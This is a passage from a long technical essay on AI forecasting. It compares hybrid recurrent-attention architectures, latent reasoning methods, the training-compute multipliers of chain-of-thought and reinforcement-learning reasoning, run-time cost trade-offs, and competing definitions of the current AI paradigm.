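The proportion of attention matters too. In smaller tests with equal FLOP, *Kimi Linear* reports the lowest validation loss with three recurrent layers per attention layer. With fifteen, the loss was slightly higher than with attention alone. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which fitted its scaling laws to training loss, found that seven worked well at large budgets. This is consistent with *Kimi Linear*, where seven did as well as three on training loss and was worse only on a validation set whose text differed from the training data.

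### Constant factor or growing advantage?

To see whether the hybrid's advantage depends on scale, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted the Chinchilla law to each design and found no statistically reliable difference in the exponents. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the constant B, which sets the error due to limited data, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. If the other constants are equal, the transformer needs

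(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as much text as a hybrid of the same size to reach the same loss, whatever the size. This is a fixed multiple of compute, and it is fairly close to the 1.5 from the full-scale runs.

They also project that the saving in text grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. That projection uses a fit that lets the exponents differ, even though the differences are within the noise. At 10²² FLOP, the same fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The evidence for a growing multiplier is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a constant one.

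The advantage does grow with text length in some tests of recall. On RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts, the Olmo hybrid scored 3 points below the original model at 4,000 tokens but 6 points above it at 64,000. The paper's headline gain of 14 points at 64,000 tokens includes the effect of a separate change to how the hybrid encodes position. At 128,000 tokens, Kimi Linear scored 84.3%, full attention 81.3%, and the ordinary Gated DeltaNet hybrid 80.5%. A good hybrid can therefore match or modestly exceed full attention on long texts, but not every hybrid does.

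### Speed

The run-time savings are larger. Lahoti and colleagues timed models that read a text and then wrote an equally long one. At 512 tokens, Mamba-3 and a somewhat smaller transformer, Llama-3.2-1B, took about the same time. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took 6.9 times as long. Nearly all the difference came from writing, and the transformer was faster at reading.

Beck and colleagues found that the xLSTM produced its first token 30–50% sooner than a transformer of the same size after a 16,000-token prompt. In the Kimi team's tests, the hybrid processed texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed as full attention. The results probably differ because the models and software differ. At 1 million tokens, the hybrid processed text 2.9 times as fast as full attention. It could also generate up to 6 times as many tokens per second at that length, partly because it needed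 up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens.

FLOP counts don't measure these savings well. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295 operations for every byte it moves from memory, but a Mamba layer generating text does only about 2.5, so most of the chip's computing power goes unused. One version of Mamba-3 uses this spare capacity to do up to four times as many FLOP as Mamba-2 when generating text, in about the same time. A forecaster who counted only FLOP would therefore greatly overestimate how much more this version costs to run.

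### Tasks that transformers can't do

So far, the gains are savings on tasks that transformers can already do. Some recurrent layers can also solve problems that a transformer can't solve without writing out intermediate steps.

One example is the shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps five objects and the player has to say where each one ends up. Tracking them means applying the swaps in order. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer can't do this for arbitrarily many swaps, because it has a fixed number of layers. A recurrent layer can store the current arrangement in its state and update it after every swap.

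But the layer needs the right update rule. A simpler version of the problem is tracking whether a text has contained an odd or even number of 1s. A state can do this by changing sign each time it reads a 1. In Mamba-2, α_t is always positive, so it can shrink the old state but never flip its sign. On this task, with scores adjusted for guessing, Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, while Mamba-3, which can rotate its state, scored 100%. Gated DeltaNet also scored 100%, but only in a version whose erasing step can overshoot and reverse the sign of what it erases.

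Attention and recurrence can also do more together than separately. Merrill and colleagues gave models a program that shuffles several variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. In a hybrid model, the recurrent layers can track the variables and the attention layers can find the entry. The hybrid remained almost perfect as the programs got longer, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model both got worse.

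For long enough versions of these tasks, the compute multiplier relative to a transformer that answers directly is infinite. But using that figure to forecast general capabilities would be wrong, because a transformer can overcome the limit by writing down the arrangement after each swap, which uses more run-time compute.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the extra abilities also explain the hybrid's lower loss on ordinary text. In their theory, language modelling consists of many small tasks, and a model that can represent more of them learns more from each token. The theory correctly predicts a lower B with unchanged exponents, but it can't be the only explanation for hybrids' success. Merrill and colleagues note that neither Kimi Linear nor Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the sign-reversing version of the layer, yet Kimi Linear still beat full attention.

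### Training in parallel

Training speed is the main obstacle to making models much more sequential, which developers might want to do if sequential updates are so useful. A transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once, because the whole text is available from the start. An old LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, because it passes the state through a nonlinear function at every step.

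Mamba and its relatives avoid this by keeping the update linear. Substituting the formula for S₁ into the one for S₂ gives

S₂ = α₂α₁S₀ + α₂γ₁v₁k₁ᵀ + γ₂v₂k₂ᵀ

S₁ no longer appears, so the chip can calculate the three terms at the same time and add them up. In practice, the software divides the text into chunks, processes the tokens within each chunk in parallel, and passes the state from one chunk to the next. The total amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the text's length. The version of xLSTM that Beck and colleagues tested also uses only cells that can be trained in parallel.

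If each token instead had to wait for the model's final output on the previous token, the training run would take far longer, even with the same number of FLOP. The Kimi team trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, in batches of about 32 million tokens, or roughly 8,000 texts. The chips could work on only about 8,000 tokens at a time, one from each text, and would need 4,096 rounds to get through a batch. With thousands of chips, each would process only a few tokens per round and would spend most of its time moving parameters in and out of memory.

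Merrill and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between expressive power and parallelism. They argue that transformers give up more expressive power than they need to, since a hybrid can track changing states and still train about as efficiently. But there is probably a limit to how much expressive power developers can add without losing parallelism. Under another standard conjecture, a model that could solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently could not process long texts in parallel.

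### Reasoning in hidden states

Hidden-state reasoning gives up more parallelism than these layers do. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Coconut. Normally, a model that reasons in writing turns its final internal vector into probabilities, picks one token, and takes that token as its next input. Coconut instead uses the vector itself as the next input. After several of these steps, the model writes its answer.

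A vector can hold much more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000. A model may use only a small part of this capacity, but Hao and colleagues report that one vector can represent several possible next steps, which lets the model explore them together instead of committing to one, as it would in a written chain. They found that Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search. Those problems were chosen to need search, so the advantage may not extend to most uses of language models.

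Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and replaces the steps with vectors a few at a time, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes. The model can process all the tokens of a written chain in the training data in parallel, but it must compute the vectors one at a time because each depends on the one before. Ten of these hidden steps therefore need ten passes through the model, and the backward pass must go back through all ten.

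The disadvantage is smaller relative to reasoning training, where the model already has to write its chains one token at a time. But once a chain is written, training can process all its tokens in parallel to compute the parameter update, and hidden-state reasoning loses this parallelism too.

Later methods are meant to make hidden reasoning easier to train or to avoid retraining the main model. CODI, from 2025, trains a model to match the internal vectors of a copy that reasons in writing. SoftCoT uses a small assistant model to produce the hidden thoughts and trains only the connection between it and the main model. Soft Thinking stays closer to language because the next input is an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by each token's probability.

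Tests have moved only slightly beyond the smallest models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on GPT-2 and on newer models with about 1 and 4 billion parameters. None of these results provides a scaling law or a training-compute multiplier, so forecasts of large gains from hidden-state reasoning rest mainly on the theoretical argument about how much a vector can hold.

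## How much training compute is chain-of-thought reasoning worth?

On math and science tests, the first reasoning models scored about as well as ordinary models would have with roughly ten times the training compute, although estimates range from no gain to 100×. Reasoning models also write many times more tokens per answer, and a multiplier stated in training compute doesn't include the compute needed to generate them. Whether reasoning models save compute overall depends on how many answers they give.

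### How writing adds computation

A transformer with 20 layers can do 20 layers of sequential computation before it produces a token. In a chain of thought, each token becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer can use a result from the last. A chain of 1,000 tokens therefore allows up to 20,000 layers of sequential computation with the same parameters. The looped models described earlier add far less, because they usually make between two and eight passes per token.

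The chain also serves as memory, because attention can access any earlier step. Its main limitation is that each step has to pass through a single token, a bottleneck that hidden-state reasoning is meant to remove.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which problems become solvable when the number of written steps grows at different rates with n, the length of the input.

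| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Not every problem that involves tracking a fixed set of states, such as the shell game |
| About log n | Little more, and still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Every problem that involves tracking a fixed set of states |
| About n² | The route problem as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

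The results on what transformers can't do assume standard conjectures in complexity theory. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine (a simple theoretical model of a computer), writing one token for each step the machine takes. Their design uses an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified normalisation step, and numbers whose precision increases with the length of the text. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

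As with recurrent layers, the compute multiplier on long enough versions of these problems is infinite, but writing is an inefficient way to compute. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP on each token, and in this construction each token performs a single step of a very simple machine.

### Early conversions

In 2022, Wei and colleagues got language models to reason step by step by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no extra training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* converted the results into equivalent amounts of training compute. The tests used Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size.

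On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the 62-billion-parameter model gained more from step-by-step prompting than from growing to 540 billion parameters, a multiplier of about 9. On a task of joining letters from several words, prompting helped the smallest model more than growing to the size of the largest, a multiplier of over 67. Gains were smaller on many other tests and on newer models. The chains were up to ten times as long as the answers, which raised the compute used at run time by up to the same factor.

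The same study converted other techniques that developers apply after pre-training:

| Technique | Training-compute multiplier | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | Up to 10× |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200× |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80× |
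| Further training on carefully cleaned technical text | Over 67 on mathematics tests | 1× |
| The same, with a majority vote over many solutions | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | Over 64× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 1× |

Epoch AI summarises these estimates as usually 5–30× per technique, though the study's researchers have little confidence in any single figure. The multipliers also vary widely with the test. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions using human feedback, the estimate was over 3,900× for following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language tests. The 3,900× figure therefore does not show that human feedback is generally worth that much extra compute.

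### Reasoning training

Prompting models such as the original GPT-4 to write longer chains of thought brought smaller and smaller gains, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 overcame much of this problem through reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

In a common version of the method, the model writes 16 attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward. If four attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score +0.75 and the others −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

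The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its 2025 model R1 by rewarding correct final answers, without judging the intermediate steps. The model learned to write long chains anyway, because they led to more correct answers. The extra training took little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model, used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training.

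### Converting the gain from o1

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute chain-of-thought reasoning was worth. Using OpenAI's non-reasoning models, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to the score on a test. They then found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the training compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built on.

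On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times as much training compute. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for two mathematics tests and several other pairs of models. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model is the older one with reasoning training. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

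The true figure could well be higher. OpenAI's later models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and understates how much extra compute a given improvement is worth. On the other hand, some test questions may have leaked into the training data, and the pairings are partly guesswork. There also may not be enough text for a pre-training run many times larger than today's, in which case a very high multiplier refers to a model nobody could train.

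Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That seems doubtful, because the estimates in the section on past gains put the transformer's multiplier at 20–91 even at 2017 scales.

There is no good estimate of how fast such gains accumulate. The main published figure for post-training is 3× a year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic called it informal and gave no reasoning for it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that reasoning training can't really be quantified as efficiency. That seems too strong for tests where ordinary models also improve with scale, since Ho and Berg's calculation is meaningful there. The argument is more persuasive for tasks that ordinary models of every size fail, because there is no curve to fit.

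### Where reasoning helps less

OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Ho and Berg saw little or no benefit from reasoning on a creative-writing test and on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. But only about 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points.

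This is probably because reasoning training needs answers that a program can easily check. Epoch AI gives video editing as an example of a task where this is difficult, because judging an edit takes time and human taste. But reasoning models also do well on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers. On that benchmark, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute. Benchmarks also tend to have clear answers, so the 10% figure probably understates the share of ordinary work that benefits little from reasoning.

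Training on one subject can even make a model worse at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. A multiplier measured on mathematics is therefore weak evidence of the model's general abilities, whereas extra pre-training compute usually helps with most tasks.

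The gain also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cheng and colleagues most often found, especially in mathematics, that the trained model solved more problems than its starting model on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. In those cases, the compute multiplier is above 1 if the user wants one answer but below 1 if the user can check a thousand. This suggests that training often makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

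There are exceptions. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in Qwen's solutions. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts. The original model might have found those strategies with more attempts.

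### Better reinforcement learning

Once developers use reinforcement learning, they can improve the method itself. Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the slope. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the result at 100,000.

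Some changes mainly affected the slope, including changes to the order in which the model sees problems, how the calculation averages over attempts, and a system that lets some chips keep generating new attempts while others update the model. The last change reduces idle time. Because Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, its benefit is partly an engineering gain that would not appear in a FLOP count.

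In one comparison, replacing an older training loss (the formula that turns rewards into updates) with a newer one raised B from 1.77 to 2.01 and left the ceiling about the same. If C_mid were also the same, the newer loss would need 14% less compute to reach 90% of the total gain (a multiplier of about 1.16) and 27% less to reach 99% (about 1.36). Even this fairly small change in slope therefore gives a multiplier that varies with scale.

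Other changes raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer increased A from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. The multiplier is infinite for scores above 0.52, as it is in pre-training when a change lowers the loss floor. But the ceilings depend on the rest of the method, and more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once all the other improvements were in place.

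Allowing longer chains also raised the model's performance ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues increased the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the version with the lower limit.

These multipliers apply only to the compute spent on reinforcement learning. If that is 3.75% of pre-training compute, as it was for R1-Zero, then doubling its efficiency saves less than 2% of total training compute. For the same reason, early growth in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute. Starting from R1-Zero's proportions, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total by about a third, but the next tenfold increase more than triples it.

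According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute grew more than 10× between o1 and its successor o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that if such jumps continued every few months, reasoning training would reach the limit of total training compute in perhaps a year. The compute used for reasoning training would then grow about 4× a year, the same rate as total training compute. Part of what looked like a large algorithmic gain in the first reasoning models was therefore rapid growth in compute from a very small base, which developers can't repeat.

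### The cost of every answer

In an invented example, reasoning training has a multiplier of 10 but makes answers 20 times as long. A developer has trained an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's answers are 500 tokens long and take 10¹⁴ FLOP each. The developer wants a better model and has two options.

The first option is to use ten times as much compute for ordinary training. At the usual ratio of text to parameters, the new model has about 316 billion parameters and takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Because the model is larger, each 500-token answer now takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

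The second option is reasoning training, which adds so little training compute that the example ignores it. Training stays at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but each answer is now 10,000 tokens long and takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The two options use the same total compute when the number of answers is

(1.2 × 10²⁵ − 1.2 × 10²⁴) / (2 × 10¹⁵ − 3.2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.4 billion

| Answers given | Total FLOP, larger ordinary model | Total FLOP, reasoning model | Ratio |
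|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 |
| 6.4 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| 100 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 |

A service giving a billion answers a day would pass the break-even point within a week. The example somewhat understates the compute that reasoning uses, because it leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the chain.

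Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that developers should generally use similar amounts of compute for training and for answering. A developer who followed this rule with the original model in the example would generate 12 billion answers. At that volume, the reasoning model uses about 60% more total compute than the larger ordinary one.

The result changes if only hard questions need long answers. Suppose the model reasons at length on one question in ten and gives ordinary answers to the rest. The average answer then takes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than the larger model needs for every answer, so the reasoning model uses less compute however many questions it answers. Adjusting the length of reasoning to the question is an advantage over using a larger model, which needs more compute even for easy questions.

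The right figure depends on what is being forecast. The training multiplier of 10 is reasonable for predicting when an AI system will first solve some problem, because a single answer takes almost no compute compared with training. A forecaster predicting how much work a fixed number of chips can do also has to count the tokens. In the example, the chips can produce less than a sixth as many long reasoning answers as answers from the larger ordinary model.

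### Longer chains or better ones?

A reasoning model can do better because it writes more tokens or because each token contributes more to the answer. Only the second reduces the run-time compute needed for a given result. Comparing models at the same number of tokens can separate the two effects.

Suppose an ordinary model scores 40% with 500 tokens per answer. After reasoning training, it scores 50% with 500 tokens and 80% with 10,000. Better reasoning per token accounts for 10 points of the gain, and the other 30 come from writing more, although the model could not have used the extra tokens well without the training. If a later model of the same size scores 80% with 2,500 tokens, it is four times as efficient at run time.

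Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking". Ho and Berg attributed its improvement without extended thinking to reasoning training, and the further improvement with it to longer thinking. They found that each contributed about half the gain. As a rough estimate, if the total gain is equivalent to 10× more training compute, each half is worth about 3×, since the two factors multiply.

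Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking increased the number by another 10–20×. Half of the gain was credited to training, but if a given percentage increase in tokens helped equally in both cases, longer answers explain about a third of that half. Better reasoning at a fixed length would then be worth only about 2× in training compute, and longer answers would account for the remaining factor of 5. This is a crude calculation from one pair of models, but it suggests that most of the original 10× came from using more compute at run time.

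Later models can reach the same performance with fewer tokens and at lower cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to match that score. The cost fell only by a factor of about 3, because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If the higher price reflects a larger model, some of the reduction in tokens came from doing more computation per token.

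### Does the run-time burden last?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress depends heavily on spending on compute at run time. He thinks reinforcement learning has poor direct returns and helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, but they have to pay for every long answer. Ord expects progress from scaling compute to weaken substantially as reinforcement learning approaches its limits.

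Ord's evidence on the returns to run-time compute and reinforcement learning comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. According to Epoch AI, the charts show that 100 times as much run-time compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord takes the slope for reinforcement learning to be half the slope for run-time compute, so matching the gain from run-time compute would require about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

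The factor of 10,000 is a fragile estimate, and taking the 33-point gain literally lowers it to about 4,000. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the charts contain few data points. Better methods could also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of a widely used older one. If OpenAI achieved a similar improvement, the 10,000 would fall to 100. But those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that such an improvement is possible.

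Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the gain, but replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly, by a very rough estimate of 5–10× a year. The savings come from cheaper chips, smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and shorter chains of thought. At 10× a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

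The best evidence for this comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how fast the price of running a test fell for models with the same score. It combines each model's price per token with the number of tokens the model used on the test, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. The data run from April 2024 to late 2025 and include 93 models for GPQA Diamond.

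Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the price of a given level of performance fell by 5–10× a year on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics test. Across all models, it fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two. On a software engineering test with only 19 models, the estimate was so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. The rate also varied with capability, from 1.7× a year for the weakest group on GPQA Diamond to 31× for the strongest.

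Prices can fall because of competition as well as better technology. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can sell access to. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year for algorithmic progress in run-time efficiency. They also found that the cost of running a whole test on new models had stayed flat or risen, because better models were larger and wrote longer chains of thought.

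Both sides can therefore be right, because Ord describes the cost of the most capable models when they first appear, while Epoch AI describes how the cost of a fixed capability changes afterwards. Epoch AI acknowledges that this cost might fall more slowly in future, since very small models may never be capable agents, and that benchmarks may make distilled models look better than they are. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI also expects a compute shortage to raise the price of frontier capabilities while smaller models continue to catch up.

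Higher spending per task isn't always a sign of inefficiency. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now complete larger tasks, which take more tokens, just as they would take a person more hours. It argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable run-time spending. A fair test of the burden of run-time spending would compare the cost of the same task over time, or compare the cost of a larger task with what a person would charge for it.

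The accounting problem remains even if prices fall rapidly. Cheaper chips and more efficient software reduce the cost of ordinary answers too, so in the invented example a reasoning answer would still take about six times as much compute as one from the larger ordinary model. That ratio falls only if reasoning models need fewer tokens or if their compute per token falls faster than that of ordinary models. We can't tell from the fall in the total price of running a benchmark how much of the improvement came from a lower ratio.

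## What do forecasters include in the current paradigm?

The broadest definitions of the current paradigm cover almost any system that learns from a lot of data and compute, while the narrowest cover only language models trained mainly to predict text. Looped transformers and fixed-state layers are ordinary improvements under nearly all of these definitions. Forecasters disagree mainly about reasoning training and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its developer releases it. Today's models mostly can't do this, because developers fix the parameters once training ends.

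### Google DeepMind's two definitions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The plan assumes that the current paradigm will continue, and they define that paradigm by three ideas:

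- Scaling up computation and data is important.
- Learning and search are the main ways of turning computation and data into capabilities.
- Better algorithms matter because they let learning and search use computation and data more efficiently.

The definition is broad and doesn't mention transformers. One of its examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, which combined trained networks with a search over possible moves. Shah and colleagues also include tool use and agents built from language models. Their two examples of what clearly falls outside the paradigm are systems that make minimal use of learning, such as the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s, and emulated people, which would require uploading human minds to computers.

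They name two findings that would falsify their assumption. One is that progress slows to a crawl indefinitely before AI becomes capable enough to cause severe harm. Much of their research would then be irrelevant, but the danger it addresses would no longer be a concern either. The other is that a new paradigm replaces the current one, which would force them to rethink the plan from the start.

They consider the second unlikely in the near future because money, hardware and trained researchers are committed to current methods, and developers have little reason to fund alternatives while those methods keep working. They know of no alternative, established or early-stage, that looks nearly competitive. They concede that the rising cost of frontier training gives developers more reason to look for something cheaper.

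The definition is so broad that the assumption is fairly safe. An entirely new kind of neural network would count as a continuation of the current paradigm, even if its scaling exponent were much steeper than the transformer's. This breadth suits the definition's purpose, since their safety methods depend on AI systems learning from feedback and not on architectural details. It is less helpful to someone extrapolating effective compute, who needs to know whether the exponent will change.

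Shah and colleagues' definition of the current paradigm covers more than their safety plan does. The plan sets aside the risk that a model's goals drift as it reasons and learns new concepts while running. One of their reasons is that current architectures give up long sequential reasoning in return for parallel training, so reasoning powerful enough to cause such drift might require "significant architectural innovation." Their definition would include such an innovation, but the resulting system could have risks that the plan doesn't directly address.

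Another DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), shares three authors with the first and defines the current paradigm more narrowly, as a particular way of building a model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Developers pre-train a large transformer on human-generated data, fine-tune it in several stages that include reinforcement learning, and then freeze its parameters. Chain-of-thought reasoning, document retrieval and tool use make the finished model more capable.

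Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this won't be enough for AGI, even though they set the bar at roughly median human ability, while Shah and colleagues set it at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Genewein and colleagues divide the possible additions into evolutions and shifts. Evolutions are topics that a large, active research community already studies with frontier-scale models, including continual learning, better training for agents, and near-unlimited context through some form of recurrence or memory. Shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, and are much harder to predict.

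This distinction is useful, but it depends partly on how many people work on an idea, so a technique could change categories just by becoming popular. Continual learning would remove a defining feature of the current paradigm, its frozen parameters, yet it counts as an evolution because so many researchers are pursuing it.

Some of the paper's own examples are hard to place:

- It lists explicit world models (internal models of how an environment behaves) as a possible shift, but also discusses learned internal world models among the evolutions.
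- Pre-training based on reinforcement learning would be a shift. But the paper also notes that the later training stages, which often use reinforcement learning, have started to match or overtake pre-training in compute. If this continues, there may be no obvious point at which the shift happens.
- A shift might overcome limits that complexity theory places on current architectures. Some recurrent layers already do this on tasks like the shell game, and the paper discusses recurrent designs such as Mamba as evolutions.

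The boundary between evolutions and scaling is also unclear. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5× from hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and round the result down to 10× annual growth in effective compute. They discuss mixture-of-experts models under scaling but Mamba under paradigm shifts and evolutions, although both reduce the compute needed per token. A forecaster who extrapolated the 3× algorithmic gain and then added a separate gain for recurrent layers such as Mamba's could easily count the same improvement twice.

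### A second scaling paradigm

*Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a set of lecture slides by Jason Wei, defines scaling as moving along a continuous axis, usually compute, data or model size, while expecting "sustained improvement." Wei led the 2022 work on step-by-step prompting and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI.

He contrasts this with deep learning before 2017, when researchers improved results on a fixed benchmark through better architectures, better optimisers and careful tuning. Each improvement needed a new idea, whereas with scaling a developer can keep improving a model by spending more on the same idea.

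Wei counts two scaling paradigms so far. The first, which began in 2018 and was still going when he made the slides, is scaling up next-word prediction. Its weakness is that a model uses the same computation per word on hard questions as on easy ones. The second is scaling up reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which also lets developers scale how long a model thinks before it answers.

Under this definition, Wei counts reasoning training as both a new paradigm and a form of scaling. A forecaster who had to assign it to either a compute-scaling scenario or a paradigm-change scenario couldn't use the definition to choose between them. Wei also doesn't think the second paradigm has replaced the first, and developers now scale the two together.

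Looping and fixed-state layers look more like the pre-2017 kind of progress. Looping can be scaled along one axis, the number of passes, but the benefit levels off too early to count as sustained improvement in Wei's sense. A better architecture can still make scaling along the main axes more productive.

### Three critics of scaling

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he described the industry's bet that large language models (LLMs) will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS." He wants AI systems to learn mainly from video, audio and other data about the physical world. He calls this the third revolution in AI, after deep learning and chatbots, in remarks to *Le Monde* quoted by the French data protection authority (CNIL) in *From language models to world models*.

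LeCun defines the current paradigm as generative models, which try to produce the next word or the next video frame in full. "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world," he says in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. His alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract representation of a video and predicts what will happen in that representation, ignoring unpredictable details.

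But JEPA is still a neural network that learns from a lot of data, and LeCun wants to use world models for planning, which is a kind of search. His approach would easily fit DeepMind's broad definition. Even if LeCun is completely right about LLMs, Shah and colleagues could still be right that the current paradigm will continue.

He doesn't think reasoning training solves the problem. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he calls chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" of getting a text predictor to approach reasoning, and says that LLMs can't really search for an answer. The complaint about efficiency is partly fair, since each written step has to pass through a single token. But the claim about search seems too strong, because reasoning models can try one approach in writing, reject it and try another, which is at least a crude form of search.

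LeCun thinks continual learning requires a different design. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that "the ability to learn as humans do" is out of reach for current models. They propose an architecture with one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to switch between them.

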